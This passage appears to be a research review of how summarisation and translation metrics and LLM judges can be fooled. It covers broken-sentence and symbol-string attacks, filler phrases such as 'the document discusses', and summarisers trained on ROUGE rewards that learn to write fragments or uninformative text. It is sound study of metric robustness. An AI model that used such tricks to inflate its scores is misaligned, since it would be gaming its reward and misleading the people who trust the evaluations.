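Jonas Sjöbergh's *Older Versions of the ROUGEeval Summarization Evaluation System Were Easier to Fool* (2007) gave an early demonstration that summaries can get high ROUGE scores even when human readers would not consider them good. Sjöbergh's program built a Markov model of the source text, which records which words tend to follow which, and generated summaries by greedily choosing the most promising word at each step. Neighbouring words in the output therefore also tend to be neighbours somewhere in the source. As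 a result, many of the word pairs can match a reference that borrows the source's phrasing, even if the text as a whole makes no sense.

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, used CNN/Daily Mail news articles to build one system that would fool ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR at once. METEOR counts matching words but also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word. For ROUGE, they trained a language model to predict whether each word of an article would appear in the reference once, twice or not at all. About three-quarters of the words in the references occur in the articles, so these predictions can cover most of what ROUGE-1 counts. A simple procedure then repeatedly copied the longest unbroken run of words predicted to appear, crossing those words off the list each time, until no run of at least three words was left.

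For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, the output starts with an almost normal sentence and ends in fragments such as "three in the. the Ashes and he s." It scored 56.8 on ROUGE-1, while the summary by SimCLS, which chooses among BART's candidate summaries, scored 55.5.

With BERTScore's default settings, a single full stop scored about 89.2 out of 100 on average when compared with ordinary sentences. This was higher than any of the real summarisers in the comparison, which scored between 86.4 and 88.9. A full stop scores zero on ROUGE, however, so Mu and Lim searched for a long string of punctuation and other symbols that also did well on BERTScore. They made it longer than 512 tokens, the most that the underlying language model can process, and put it in front of the broken sentences. BERTScore then scored only the symbols, while ROUGE ignored them and scored the words.

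| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer Generator | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Symbols and broken sentences, runs of 3 or more words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| Symbols and broken sentences, runs of 2 or more words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

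Allowing shorter runs raised ROUGE-1 and lowered ROUGE-2, as expected from text with more breaks. Neither version beat SimCLS on every metric. But when Mu and Lim averaged each system's rank on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, the nonsense text came second, behind SimCLS and ahead of BART.

ROUGE's score for this text was partly justified. The language model had learned which words of an article the references tend to include, and choosing content is part of summarising. But the score did not reflect that the chosen words no longer formed statements.

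A filter for strange symbols would catch the first half of the output, but the broken sentences are harder to screen out. On 100 articles, a grammar-correction tool gave them the worst result of any system. But a second check, which compared the grammatical relations in each output with those in the reference, gave them 0.168, almost the same as BART's 0.170 and better than Pointer Generator's 0.131.

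### Empty phrases that raise factual consistency scores

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for loopholes in six factual consistency metrics. QuestEval uses question answering, SummaC-Conv uses entailment, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for evaluation. The sixth metric prompts GPT-4o-mini for a rating. They searched the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each metric for unusually common word pairs, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary agreed with the document, and varied its wording slightly for each metric.

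Neither phrase contains any information about the source. Yet the phrases alone, submitted in place of a summary, scored more than 0.2 points higher than the original summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which all use a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the phrases to the end of existing summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. The increase was often larger than the difference in scores between large models such as GPT-4 and smaller ones such as Llama-7B.

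Averaging explains part of this. Suppose a metric scores each sentence separately and takes the mean. If a summary has $n$ sentences with an average score of $s$, and the added phrase scores $a$, the total rises by

$$\frac{ns+a}{n+1} - s = \frac{a-s}{n+1}$$

In one of Ramprasad and Wallace's examples, which they picked for effect, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has "structural memory" and 0.98 to "The document discusses". The formula predicts 0.49 for the two together, which matches MiniCheck's score. For their UniEval example, it predicts 0.735 and the recorded score is 0.74. In the other two examples, the scores rose by more than averaging can explain. The formula predicts 0.63 for both, but the score went from 0.33 to 0.76 on AlignScore and from 0.26 to 0.85 on SummaC-Conv. In those cases, the phrase seems to have made the original claim look better supported as well.

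The high scores for the phrases on their own are arguably correct, because a phrase with no content makes no unsupported claims. On this view, the loophole comes from using a consistency metric without also checking that the summary contains useful information. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend that metrics prioritise a summary's main content for this reason. Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the average would stop filler from hiding an error, but "The document discusses" would still score 0.98 by itself.

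Sentences copied from the source cause a similar problem, and summarisers are much more likely to produce them. The researchers had GPT-4 add an irrelevant source sentence to summaries that each contained a factual error. Most of the metrics gave the longer versions disproportionately higher scores, even though the error remained. The increase was often at least as large as the increase from a human correction of the error. QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini were exceptions. A summariser rewarded by one of the affected metrics could therefore gain as much from padding its summaries with copied text as from getting its facts right.

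Some metrics also react to harmless changes of wording. MiniCheck and UniEval scores often fell when GPT-4 rephrased a statement using a negation that kept its meaning. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated this kind of test on science fiction stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. UniEval and a larger version of MiniCheck were relatively stable overall, but both still had trouble with negation. AlignScore scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased or shortened. The study did not test the empty phrases, but UniEval's vulnerability to them suggests that a metric can be fairly steady under paraphrase and still be easy to game.

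### How LLM judges respond

GPT-4o-mini held up best in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. The empty phrases hardly changed its ratings, and it consistently rated corrected summaries above the faulty originals. Its weakness was that it tended to rely on facts from its training. The researchers gave it documents based on Wikipedia, some altered to contain false information, each with one claim that the document supported and one that it did not. With unaltered documents, GPT-4o-mini rated the unsupported claim higher 0.2% of the time. This rose to 3.1% when the document was false and the unsupported claim was true in the real world, and the gap between its ratings of supported and unsupported claims narrowed. A summariser trained on such ratings might score slightly higher by adding true facts that the source does not mention.

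Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested four newer or comparable LLM judges, this time with a reference summary to compare against. Two of their datasets, SummEval and SPACE (a collection of opinion summaries), were for summarisation. Adding meaningless filler did not significantly raise any judge's average score on either dataset, but having an LLM rephrase the summary significantly raised the average in five of eight tests. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher scores to rephrased summaries on both datasets, while neither change significantly raised GPT-5-mini's average score on either.

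Not all of these increases are necessarily errors. Many SummEval summaries come from old systems that wrote clumsily, so a modern model may have improved them by rewriting them. Xu and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write new summaries from only the headline and opening paragraph of each SummEval article. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these 0.28 standard deviations higher than the originals. Some of this increase may be deserved, since news articles usually put the main points first, but the judge may also have favoured text by a model from its own family. On SPACE, the same treatment lowered the scores from every judge.

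Across peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, the four LLM judges agreed with human ratings better than nearly all the other metrics did, but they were also the easiest to manipulate. Between 18 and 26 of 30 manipulation tests succeeded against each of them. Most of those successes involved peer reviews, where the researchers also tried making the opinions more extreme or more cautious.

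Xu and colleagues also built a metric that resisted all 30 manipulations. It splits the reference summary $y$ into individual statements and asks an LLM which of them the summary $x$ supports. It then does the same with a reference $y^-$ for an unrelated article. If $p$ is the share of statements supported, the score is

$$S(x) = p(x,y) - p(x,y^-)$$

Vague text that would fit any article adds about as much to the second term as to the first, so it doesn't raise the score. But this metric agreed less with human ratings on SummEval, with a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5-mini when asked directly for a score.

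### Raising the score without changing the summary

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) raised a standard baseline's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail from 40.34 to 73.89 without changing a word of its summaries. The baseline, Lead-3, copies the first three sentences of an article. Grusky got the higher score by evaluating the same summaries with another published software package, and called the result "Rogue-3". BRIO, the best real system in the comparison, scored 47.78.

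A bug in the package made it treat every character as a word. Two English texts of similar length share many letters whatever they are about. In the example from the first section, the accurate paraphrase "Judges dismissed the challenge on Monday" had a ROUGE-1 of 0.46 against its reference. Counting letters instead of words raises this to 0.65.

Rogue-3's gain comes entirely from a faulty measurement, so it disappears when the standard software is used. The broken sentences and empty phrases, however, exploit what a metric really measures, so anyone who runs the metric correctly will still get the inflated scores. If every team used the same faulty package, all their scores would be too high, but the ranking might barely change. Comparisons are more likely to mislead when the scores come from different packages or settings.

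Such comparisons are common. Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers that used ROUGE and found that only 5% listed their settings and 35% cited a software package. Of the packages cited, 76% produced incorrect scores in at least some configurations. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used faulty software, assuming that papers without a citation made similar choices. Some faults are less serious than the one behind Rogue-3. One popular package is wrong only because it always applies stemming, which strips word endings so that "rejects" matches "rejected".

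Even ordinary settings can change a score by more than the difference between systems. Stemming alone raised Lead-3's ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points, while the top five systems on CNN/Daily Mail were 0.50 points apart on average. Mu and Lim's broken sentences beat SimCLS on ROUGE-1 by at most 1.51 points, which means little unless the settings match. According to Grusky, the published scores of SimCLS appear to include stemming, while those of BART do not. But whatever the settings, the broken sentences don't deserve to score close to the best summarisers.

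### From a loophole to a trained summariser

Developers could object that these tests are unfair, because nobody designed the metrics for broken sentences or strings of symbols. Mu and Lim acknowledge that researchers originally used ROUGE to judge summaries made of whole sentences copied from documents, where fluency was almost guaranteed. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers usually present factual consistency metrics as suitable for any document and any summary, so it is unclear what would fall outside their range.

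Most metrics give low scores to bad summaries that nobody has tailored to them. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes an accidental test in which GPT-4's summaries of 45 meetings were paired with the wrong meetings. Almost all the metrics gave these summaries much lower scores. The only LLM rating that did not distinguish them was for grammar, which the mix-up would not affect.

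How much the objection matters depends on what the metric is for. Someone ranking summarisers that learned only by imitation has little reason to worry that a full stop can score 89. Mu and Lim accept that their attack does not cast doubt on the practical value of most existing summarisers, since most learned this way. But *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* says that reinforcement learning with evaluation metrics as rewards is widely used. Such training may push a summariser's output outside the range that the metric's designers had in mind.

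Constructed examples prove that a metric can be exploited, but they don't show that training on it will produce summaries that exploit it. For ROUGE, there is evidence that it can. The summariser that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L alone ended its summaries in fragments, much like those Mu and Lim assembled deliberately. The evidence for factual consistency metrics is more mixed. Roit and colleagues' smaller summariser raised its entailment reward by writing very short, uninformative summaries, a milder version of the empty phrase, while their larger one mostly became more accurate.

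A summariser is much less likely to discover the single full stop. BRIO trained one version of its model to rank candidates by BERTScore, but the candidates were summaries written by BART, which would hardly ever consist of one punctuation mark. A model is more likely to learn a trick that it already produces occasionally, as happened in the previous section's experiments with planted tricks and LLM judges. The phrase "the document discusses" is therefore a more realistic danger, because Ramprasad and Wallace assembled it from word pairs in summaries that already scored well, but they did not train a summariser to see whether it would adopt the phrase.

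A metric that passes these tests may still be vulnerable, because Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of manipulations. They warn that a model optimised against a metric may discover others, and they propose adding tests in which an adversary keeps searching for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information.

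## Testing a metric on summaries that were optimised for it

The clearest test of whether optimisation changes a metric's agreement with human readers would be to have people rate the same systems with and without optimisation. The main studies are less direct. Some researchers generated summaries by maximising a metric but had nobody rate them, while the datasets with human ratings mix ROUGE-trained systems with others. Metrics clearly become less reliable when used to compare good summaries with each other, but optimisation is only one of several possible causes.

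### Searching for high scores with a genetic algorithm

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, worried that researchers were testing metrics on outdated summaries. The standard human ratings came from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC) evaluations, in which systems summarised sets of news articles. By 2019 the best of those systems served mainly as baselines, so Peyrard wanted to know how metrics would behave on the higher-scoring summaries that developers were aiming for.

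The experiment covered five metrics. Besides ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and S3, Peyrard included ROUGE-WE, which counts words with similar meanings as matches, and JS-2, which compares how often each word pair occurs in the summary and in the references. On the old TAC summaries, all five agreed with human ratings about equally well, with a tau between 0.35 and 0.48, so those ratings gave little reason to choose one over another.

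Peyrard used a genetic algorithm to imitate years of development against a metric. The algorithm repeatedly keeps the best candidate summaries and recombines them to make new ones. For each topic and each metric, it produced 400 summaries, ranging from random ones to some that scored close to the maximum. Removing duplicates left 160,523 summaries. A smaller "top" set, with about 102 summaries per topic, contained those that beat LexRank, an older program that extracts a text's most central sentences, on at least one of the five metrics.

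Here is the tau between several pairs of metrics:

| Pair of metrics | All generated summaries | Old human-rated summaries | Top set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and S3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-WE | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.27 |

In the top set, six of the ten metric pairs had a negative tau. Peyrard concluded that metrics which look interchangeable on average summaries would promote very different systems once scores were high, and that reporting several of them together would no longer help.

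### Metrics disagree at the bottom too

Restricting scores to a narrow range lowers a correlation by itself, as shown by the calculation in the section on theory. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, suspected that this explained Peyrard's result. They took 500 of Peyrard's summaries for each topic and used the same algorithm to generate about 419 summaries for each of nearly 11,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They then averaged each summary's scores on six metrics and divided each article's range of average scores into three bands of equal width.

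| Pair of metrics | Dataset | Whole range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | TAC | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-1 and JS-2 | TAC | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-1 and JS-2 | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Agreement fell in every band, and on TAC none of the 15 pairs of metrics agreed least in the top band. This is strong evidence against the idea that metrics stop working specifically at high scores. The evidence from CNN/Daily Mail is less clear, since eight of the 15 pairs did agree least in the top band.

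Four of those eight pairs involved JS-2, the only one of the six metrics for which Bhandari and colleagues had not optimised any CNN/Daily Mail summaries. However, metrics left out of the optimisation did not always show lower agreement. The search on TAC had not used BERTScore, MoverScore (a similar metric) or ROUGE-1, and they showed no such drop there. The kind of reference had a more consistent effect, with metrics agreeing better when the reference reused the article's own words.

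Bhandari and colleagues also found a flaw in another of Peyrard's measurements. Peyrard had counted the summaries that scored higher than a given summary $s$ on every metric, and divided by the number that scored higher on at least one. This ratio fell as $s$ got better, apparently because consistent improvements were becoming rare. Bhandari and colleagues replaced the metrics with random numbers and saw the same decline.

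A short calculation explains why. Suppose $m$ metrics give independent random scores between 0 and 1, and $s$ scores $u$ on all of them. The expected ratio is roughly

$$\frac{F}{N} = \frac{(1-u)^m}{1-u^m}$$

With five metrics, the ratio falls from 0.33 at $u = 0.2$ to 0.03 at $u = 0.5$ and 0.0005 at $u = 0.8$, even though the metrics disagree equally at every level.

Peyrard had anticipated the objection about narrow ranges. The top set covered 38% of the full range of scores and the old human-rated summaries covered 35%, yet the metrics agreed well on the human-rated summaries. Bhandari and colleagues' middle band was about as wide, and agreement there was low. This may be because the human-rated summaries came straight from the TAC systems, without selection by score, whereas both experiments sorted summaries by the same metrics that they then compared.

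### How choosing by score creates disagreement

The calculation below illustrates this explanation and is not a result from either paper. Take two metrics with normally distributed scores and keep the top tenth of summaries. The correlation that remains depends on how "top" is defined:

| Rule for keeping a summary | Correlation if it was 0.9 before | Correlation if it was 0.5 before |
|---|---|---|
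| High on one chosen metric | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| High on the average of the two | 0.53 | −0.33 |
| High on at least one of the two | 0.45 | −0.38 |

Under the last rule, which resembles Peyrard's, a summary with a low score on one metric stays in only if it has a high score on the other. The rule removes summaries with mediocre scores on both, so the two scores tend to move in opposite directions among those that remain. Averaging the metrics, as Bhandari and colleagues did, has a similar effect, but the effect weakens as more metrics are averaged. With six metrics that all correlate with each other at 0.5, the correlation among the top tenth of summaries would be about 0.03, compared with −0.33 for two metrics.

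The selection rule probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-WE had a tau of 0.77 over the whole range, equivalent to a correlation of 0.94 for normal scores, so under this model they should have stayed clearly in agreement. Pooling may explain some of the rest. Suppose one batch of summaries is optimised for metric A and another for metric B. If the metrics correlate at 0.5 within each batch, and optimisation adds two standard deviations to the target metric's scores and nothing to the other's, pooling the two batches changes the correlation to −0.25. The same disagreement would arise on a leaderboard that compares a summariser trained on ROUGE with one trained on BERTScore, so it is not just an artefact of the experiment.

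Neither experiment shows how optimisation affects a metric's agreement with people, because nobody rated the generated summaries. Peyrard argues that when metrics disagree this much, at least some must be far from human judgement. That is plausible for pairs of metrics with strongly negative correlations, but two uncorrelated metrics could each have a correlation of 0.71 with the same human ratings. All the high-scoring summaries came from the search, so there were no equally high-scoring summaries produced without optimisation to compare them with. Both papers called for more human ratings, and Peyrard wanted them specifically for high-scoring summaries.

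### ROUGE-trained systems in SummEval

SummEval has the human ratings that these experiments lack, including ratings of the three ROUGE-trained systems named earlier, RNES, Fast-abs-rl and ROUGESal. A fourth, Improve-abs, extends the model of Paulus and colleagues, which was also trained on ROUGE. Other systems in SummEval may have been too. BanditSum learned by trial and error, but Fabbri and colleagues do not name its reward, and some experiments in the "closed book decoder" paper used a ROUGE-L reward.

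The averages that Fabbri and colleagues published are enough to roughly recalculate how well ROUGE agrees with the experts when these systems are left out. The recalculation covers 15 systems, because the published ratings and metric scores are for different versions of GPT-2 and of one Pegasus model.

| System-level tau | All 15 systems | Without the three with a stated ROUGE reward | Also without Improve-abs |
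|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L and relevance | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 and relevance | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L and coherence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-1 and coherence | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Removing the ROUGE-trained systems doubles the tau between ROUGE-L and relevance, which at first sight supports the suspicion that these systems make ROUGE look worse. The main cause is Fast-abs-rl, which has the fifth-highest ROUGE-L of the 15 systems but the third-lowest relevance.

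But removing the LEAD-3 baseline and Bottom-Up, a system that Fabbri and colleagues do not describe as ROUGE-trained, raises the same tau just as much, from 0.20 to 0.41. LEAD-3 has a low ROUGE-L and high relevance, and Bottom-Up has the reverse. With so few systems, one or two unusual ones can change the result a lot, whether or not anyone optimised them. RNES also had a ROUGE reward, and the experts rated its relevance above that of every system except LEAD-3 and the large pretrained models. The recalculation is therefore compatible with a distortion from ROUGE training, but it is weak evidence for one.

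SummEval has a further weakness that matters for optimisation. In *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023) noticed that metrics designed to measure relevance also seemed good at measuring fluency, and questioned whether they were. They took the metric with the highest correlation for each quality and damaged the summaries in a way that should lower its score. They put every verb in its dictionary form to test fluency, shuffled the sentences to test coherence, and swapped people's names to test consistency.

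The researchers damaged one system's summaries at a time and checked whether it fell below systems that had originally scored significantly lower. None of the 17 systems did so for fluency or coherence, and two did for consistency. When the researchers judged a sample of nine damaged systems by hand, all nine dropped in the ranking.

The high correlations probably arose because systems that do well on one quality tend to do well on the others. In SummEval, human ratings for relevance correlate with those for coherence (tau = 0.69) and fluency (tau = 0.61), so a metric that tracks relevance will also appear to track the other qualities. When Ernst and colleagues compared only summaries with similar relevance ratings, such metrics' correlations with coherence typically changed by 82%, and with fluency by 72%.

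When a metric correlates with a quality it doesn't directly measure, that correlation is the most likely to fail once summarisers are optimised for the metric. ROUGE seems to measure fluency because, in the systems evaluated, those with higher ROUGE scores were also more fluent. Relying on that correlation would mislead anyone judging a summariser like Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-only model, which became less readable as its ROUGE score rose.

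### The 25-system dataset

REALSumm, the other large set of ratings, comes from *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020). It contains summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles by 25 systems, of which 11 copy sentences from the article and 14 write their own. The researchers do not list which systems had trained on ROUGE, but Refresh and two versions of Fast-abs-rl were among them. They also say that the best copying system of the time relied heavily on scores for individual summaries to guide its training.

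As with the fact counts for BRIO described earlier, the human score is the share of the reference's facts that a summary contains. The study uses ROUGE recall, which measures nearly the same thing by counting words. A summariser that learned to imitate the references too closely would score well on both. The dataset can therefore show whether ROUGE-trained systems gain matching words without matching facts, but not whether their summaries read badly.

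ROUGE did well by this standard. ROUGE-2 had the highest correlation with the human scores, both across all 25 systems and across the 14 that wrote their own text. JS-2 and MoverScore, the best metrics on the TAC data, had correlations of only about 0.1 with the human scores on the systems that copied sentences.

Bhandari and colleagues then repeated the test on smaller and smaller sets of the systems that people ranked highest. Among systems that wrote their own text, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with the human scores however few systems remained. Among those that copied sentences, ROUGE's correlation improved. When both kinds were included, every metric's correlation fell as the set shrank, and some became negative.

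Each of these results comes from only a few systems, and the researchers did not test them for significance. Still, they are evidence against a general rule that ROUGE fails on good systems, or on pools that include ROUGE-trained ones. The drop in the mixed pool may instead come from comparing very different kinds of summary, since a copied sentence can match a reference's wording more easily than a paraphrase with the same facts.

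### Systems with nearly equal scores

Developers mostly need to know whether a small gain in score is real, and ROUGE is a poor guide to this. As the first section described, ROUGE-1's tau fell to nearly zero in both datasets for systems within half a point of each other. Deutsch and colleagues found a smaller drop for BERTScore, whose tau on SummEval was 0.77 over all system pairs and 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest BERTScores.

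The counts behind these figures are small. In about 20% of SummEval's 120 pairs, or 24 pairs, the two ROUGE-1 scores were within half a point of each other. For 24 pairs, a tau of 0.08 corresponds to 13 agreements and 11 disagreements. The human ranking is also uncertain, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the raters' rather than the metric's. Repeating the ratings with another random 100 articles would give a ranking whose tau with the original was only about 0.8 to 0.85.

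ROUGE had the same problem with much older systems. Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues examined TAC systems from 2008 to 2011 in *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization* (2012). ROUGE-2 and a human count of important content gave the higher score to the same system in 89% of all pairs. ROUGE-2 was wrong about half the time when two systems were less than 1.3 points apart on the 0 to 100 scale, and always right when they were more than 4 points apart.

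Developers may have tuned those systems with ROUGE by trial and error, but optimisation isn't needed to explain the pattern. Any noisy metric performs close to chance when its scores are nearly tied. Failure on close pairs is a good reason to distrust a half-point improvement, but it doesn't show whether training on ROUGE has biased the metric.

Researchers had generally trusted large differences in metric scores more than small ones, assuming that people would also prefer a system that led by 5 points or more. GPT-3 was a striking exception, because people preferred its summaries to those of systems that scored much higher.

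### GPT-3 and the reversed ranking

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three summarisers: GPT-3, BRIO and T0. GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences. BRIO's training ranked candidate summaries by the average of their ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores, according to *Abstractive Text Summarization Using the BRIO Training Paradigm* (2023). Like GPT-3, T0 followed instructions, but it had been trained on many tasks, including summarisation on the standard datasets.

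Three crowd workers judged the three summaries of each article, for 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. Each worker picked the best and worst, and could choose more than one summary as best or worst. The researchers told them to rely on their own preferences as readers. The metric scores come from 500 older articles in each of the matching test sets.

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: best | BBC: worst | BBC (XSum): ROUGE-L |
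|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

On the BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranks the three systems in the reverse of the readers' order. On CNN, it matches the readers' ranking only when comparing BRIO with T0. BERTScore and a metric based on questions about the reference also give GPT-3 the lowest score on both datasets.

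This is the clearest case of ROUGE scoring a system optimised for it above one that people liked better, but most of ROUGE's error comes from rewarding imitation of the references. Goyal and colleagues also scored PEGASUS, which had learned by imitating references and not from a ROUGE ranking. It too beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-L, by 3.5 points on CNN, 8.6 on Daily Mail and 19.0 on XSum. These leads are 52%, 77% and 93% of BRIO's, so much of the gap appears even without training on a ROUGE ranking.

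T0's scores support the same conclusion. T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-L for the three datasets it had trained on but lost on Newsroom, which it had not trained on. A summariser that learns a dataset's style gains an advantage on every metric that compares summaries with that dataset's references, even if the metric isn't used in training. Held-out reference-based metrics share this bias, so they cannot correct for it.

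In the human results, the gap between BRIO and GPT-3 on BBC articles probably exaggerates the harm from training on ROUGE. XSum's articles lack their opening sentences, so BRIO's XSum version had never learned to summarise a complete article. Its output was obviously broken for around 30% of the BBC articles, and the researchers tried to repair it by hand. GPT-3's summaries were also longer, at about 68 words against BRIO's 58 on CNN, and all three readers chose GPT-3 as the best for under 30% of articles. The same readers did not judge the older articles used for the metric scores. None of this is likely to reverse GPT-3's lead of more than 20 percentage points.

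The researchers also tried seven metrics that need no reference, including QuestEval and SummaC, but none reproduced the readers' order on both datasets. Most of the factual consistency metrics gave GPT-3 low scores on CNN, although the researchers rarely found factual errors in its summaries. Nobody had trained BRIO on these metrics, so direct optimisation does not explain the failure. However, some of the metrics were trained with reference summaries as examples of correct text, and their designers had tested them only on systems trained to imitate such references. This can bias a metric towards one style of summary even if it is never used as a reward.

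### Summaries by newer language models

Summaries from models newer than GPT-3 are harder for people to rate. In *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of summaries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two small open models wrote for 48 documents from 12 genres. Three master's students scored each summary on the four qualities used in SummEval. For individual summaries, ROUGE, BERTScore and the other reference-based metrics correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings, and less than they did with the ratings of SummEval's older systems. Adding more references improved the correlations on SummEval but not on the newer summaries.

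Casola and colleagues took one summary from each model without using a metric to select it. Low agreement on strong summaries can therefore appear without deliberate optimisation for the metric under test. Range restriction is again a likely cause, because the four models' average coherence ratings ran only from 4.42 to 4.75 out of 5, compared with 2.28 to 4.18 for SummEval's systems.

The choice of reference adds noise that can hide such small differences. When the researchers scored each human-written summary in SummEval against the others for the same article, the best and worst ROUGE-1 scores were about 35 points apart on average. Scores for the language models' summaries varied much less. With a single reference, ROUGE could easily rank the same models differently depending on who wrote the reference.

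## Evidence from machine translation, where optimised systems enter public rankings

Machine translation offers clearer evidence than the summarisation datasets, which do not always record which metrics were used to build their systems. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition in which people rate the output of many systems on the same new texts. Some entrants use a metric to choose their translations, and many describe how.

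### First in every automatic ranking

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2024 competition, which covered 11 language pairs. The organisers first ranked the entries with AutoRank, an average of two learned metrics. MetricX compares a translation with a reference, while CometKiwi compares it only with the source text. AutoRank rescales each metric's scores to run from 1, for the best system, to the number of systems. Bilingual raters then judged 10 to 15 systems per pair, in most cases by marking errors and giving each passage a score from 0 to 100.

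Tower, an entry from the company Unbabel, had an AutoRank of 1.0 in all 11 pairs. It used MBR decoding with COMET, a learned metric closely related to CometKiwi. The raters also liked Tower, but less consistently. WMT counted it among the winning systems in eight pairs, a generous count that includes English to Japanese, where five other systems had higher ratings. Tower had the highest human score outright only in English to Czech. In English to Spanish, its AutoRank lead over the second-placed system was as large as the gap between second and eleventh place, but its human score was 4.5 points below the best system's.

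The published scores can also be used to check how much Tower affected AutoRank's agreement with the raters. The table gives a rough recalculation for the pair in which Tower did best with the raters and the two in which it did worst. Its places and correlations exclude the human translations.

| Language pair | Tower's place in AutoRank | Tower's place with raters | Tau, all systems | Tau without Tower |
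|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 1st | 1st of 15 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| English to Spanish | 1st | 5th of 13 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| English to Japanese | 1st | 6th of 12 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Tower's inflated scores put the wrong system first, but they changed the correlation only moderately because Tower is in just 12 of the 78 pairs formed by 13 systems. In English to Czech, where Tower deserved first place, including it made AutoRank look slightly better.

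Kocmi and colleagues think Tower's use of COMET probably explains the mismatch. The competition results can't confirm this, because nobody rated a version of the entry that had not used COMET. MetricX also ranked Tower first everywhere, though it comes from a different developer and uses a different underlying model.

### The same translator with and without a metric

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared translations chosen using a metric with translations from greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable word at each step. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a large language model, wrote 128 candidate translations of each text, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chose among them using one of 17 metrics. On every reference-based metric, the highest-scoring translations were those that MBR decoding had chosen using that same metric.

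Human raters assessed translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, with the same rater marking the errors in every translation of a given passage. Translations selected with a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, and in four cases they were significantly worse, even though other learned metrics had scored them as significantly better. Evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection therefore did not reliably show whether the translations had improved.

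In one example, from a Chinese text about an online purchase, the seller says that an item has not shipped but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX selected a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The rater marked a serious error of meaning, but MetricX predicted a smaller penalty for this translation (0.26) than for the greedy one (0.66), which had no such error. MetricX does not use the source when it compares candidates with each other, so a fluent translation with an error can be selected if enough candidates share that error. Kovacs and colleagues found that single-metric selection often improved fluency in widely used languages but reduced accuracy in most language pairs.

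Selection worked better when many metrics took part. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system kept the one with the best average rank:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{rank}_k(y)$$

where $K$ is the number of metrics. The best of these combinations significantly beat greedy decoding with the raters, probably because a bad translation that deceives one metric does not deceive them all. It also uses up most of the metrics that could otherwise have served as held-out checks, which makes human evaluation more necessary.

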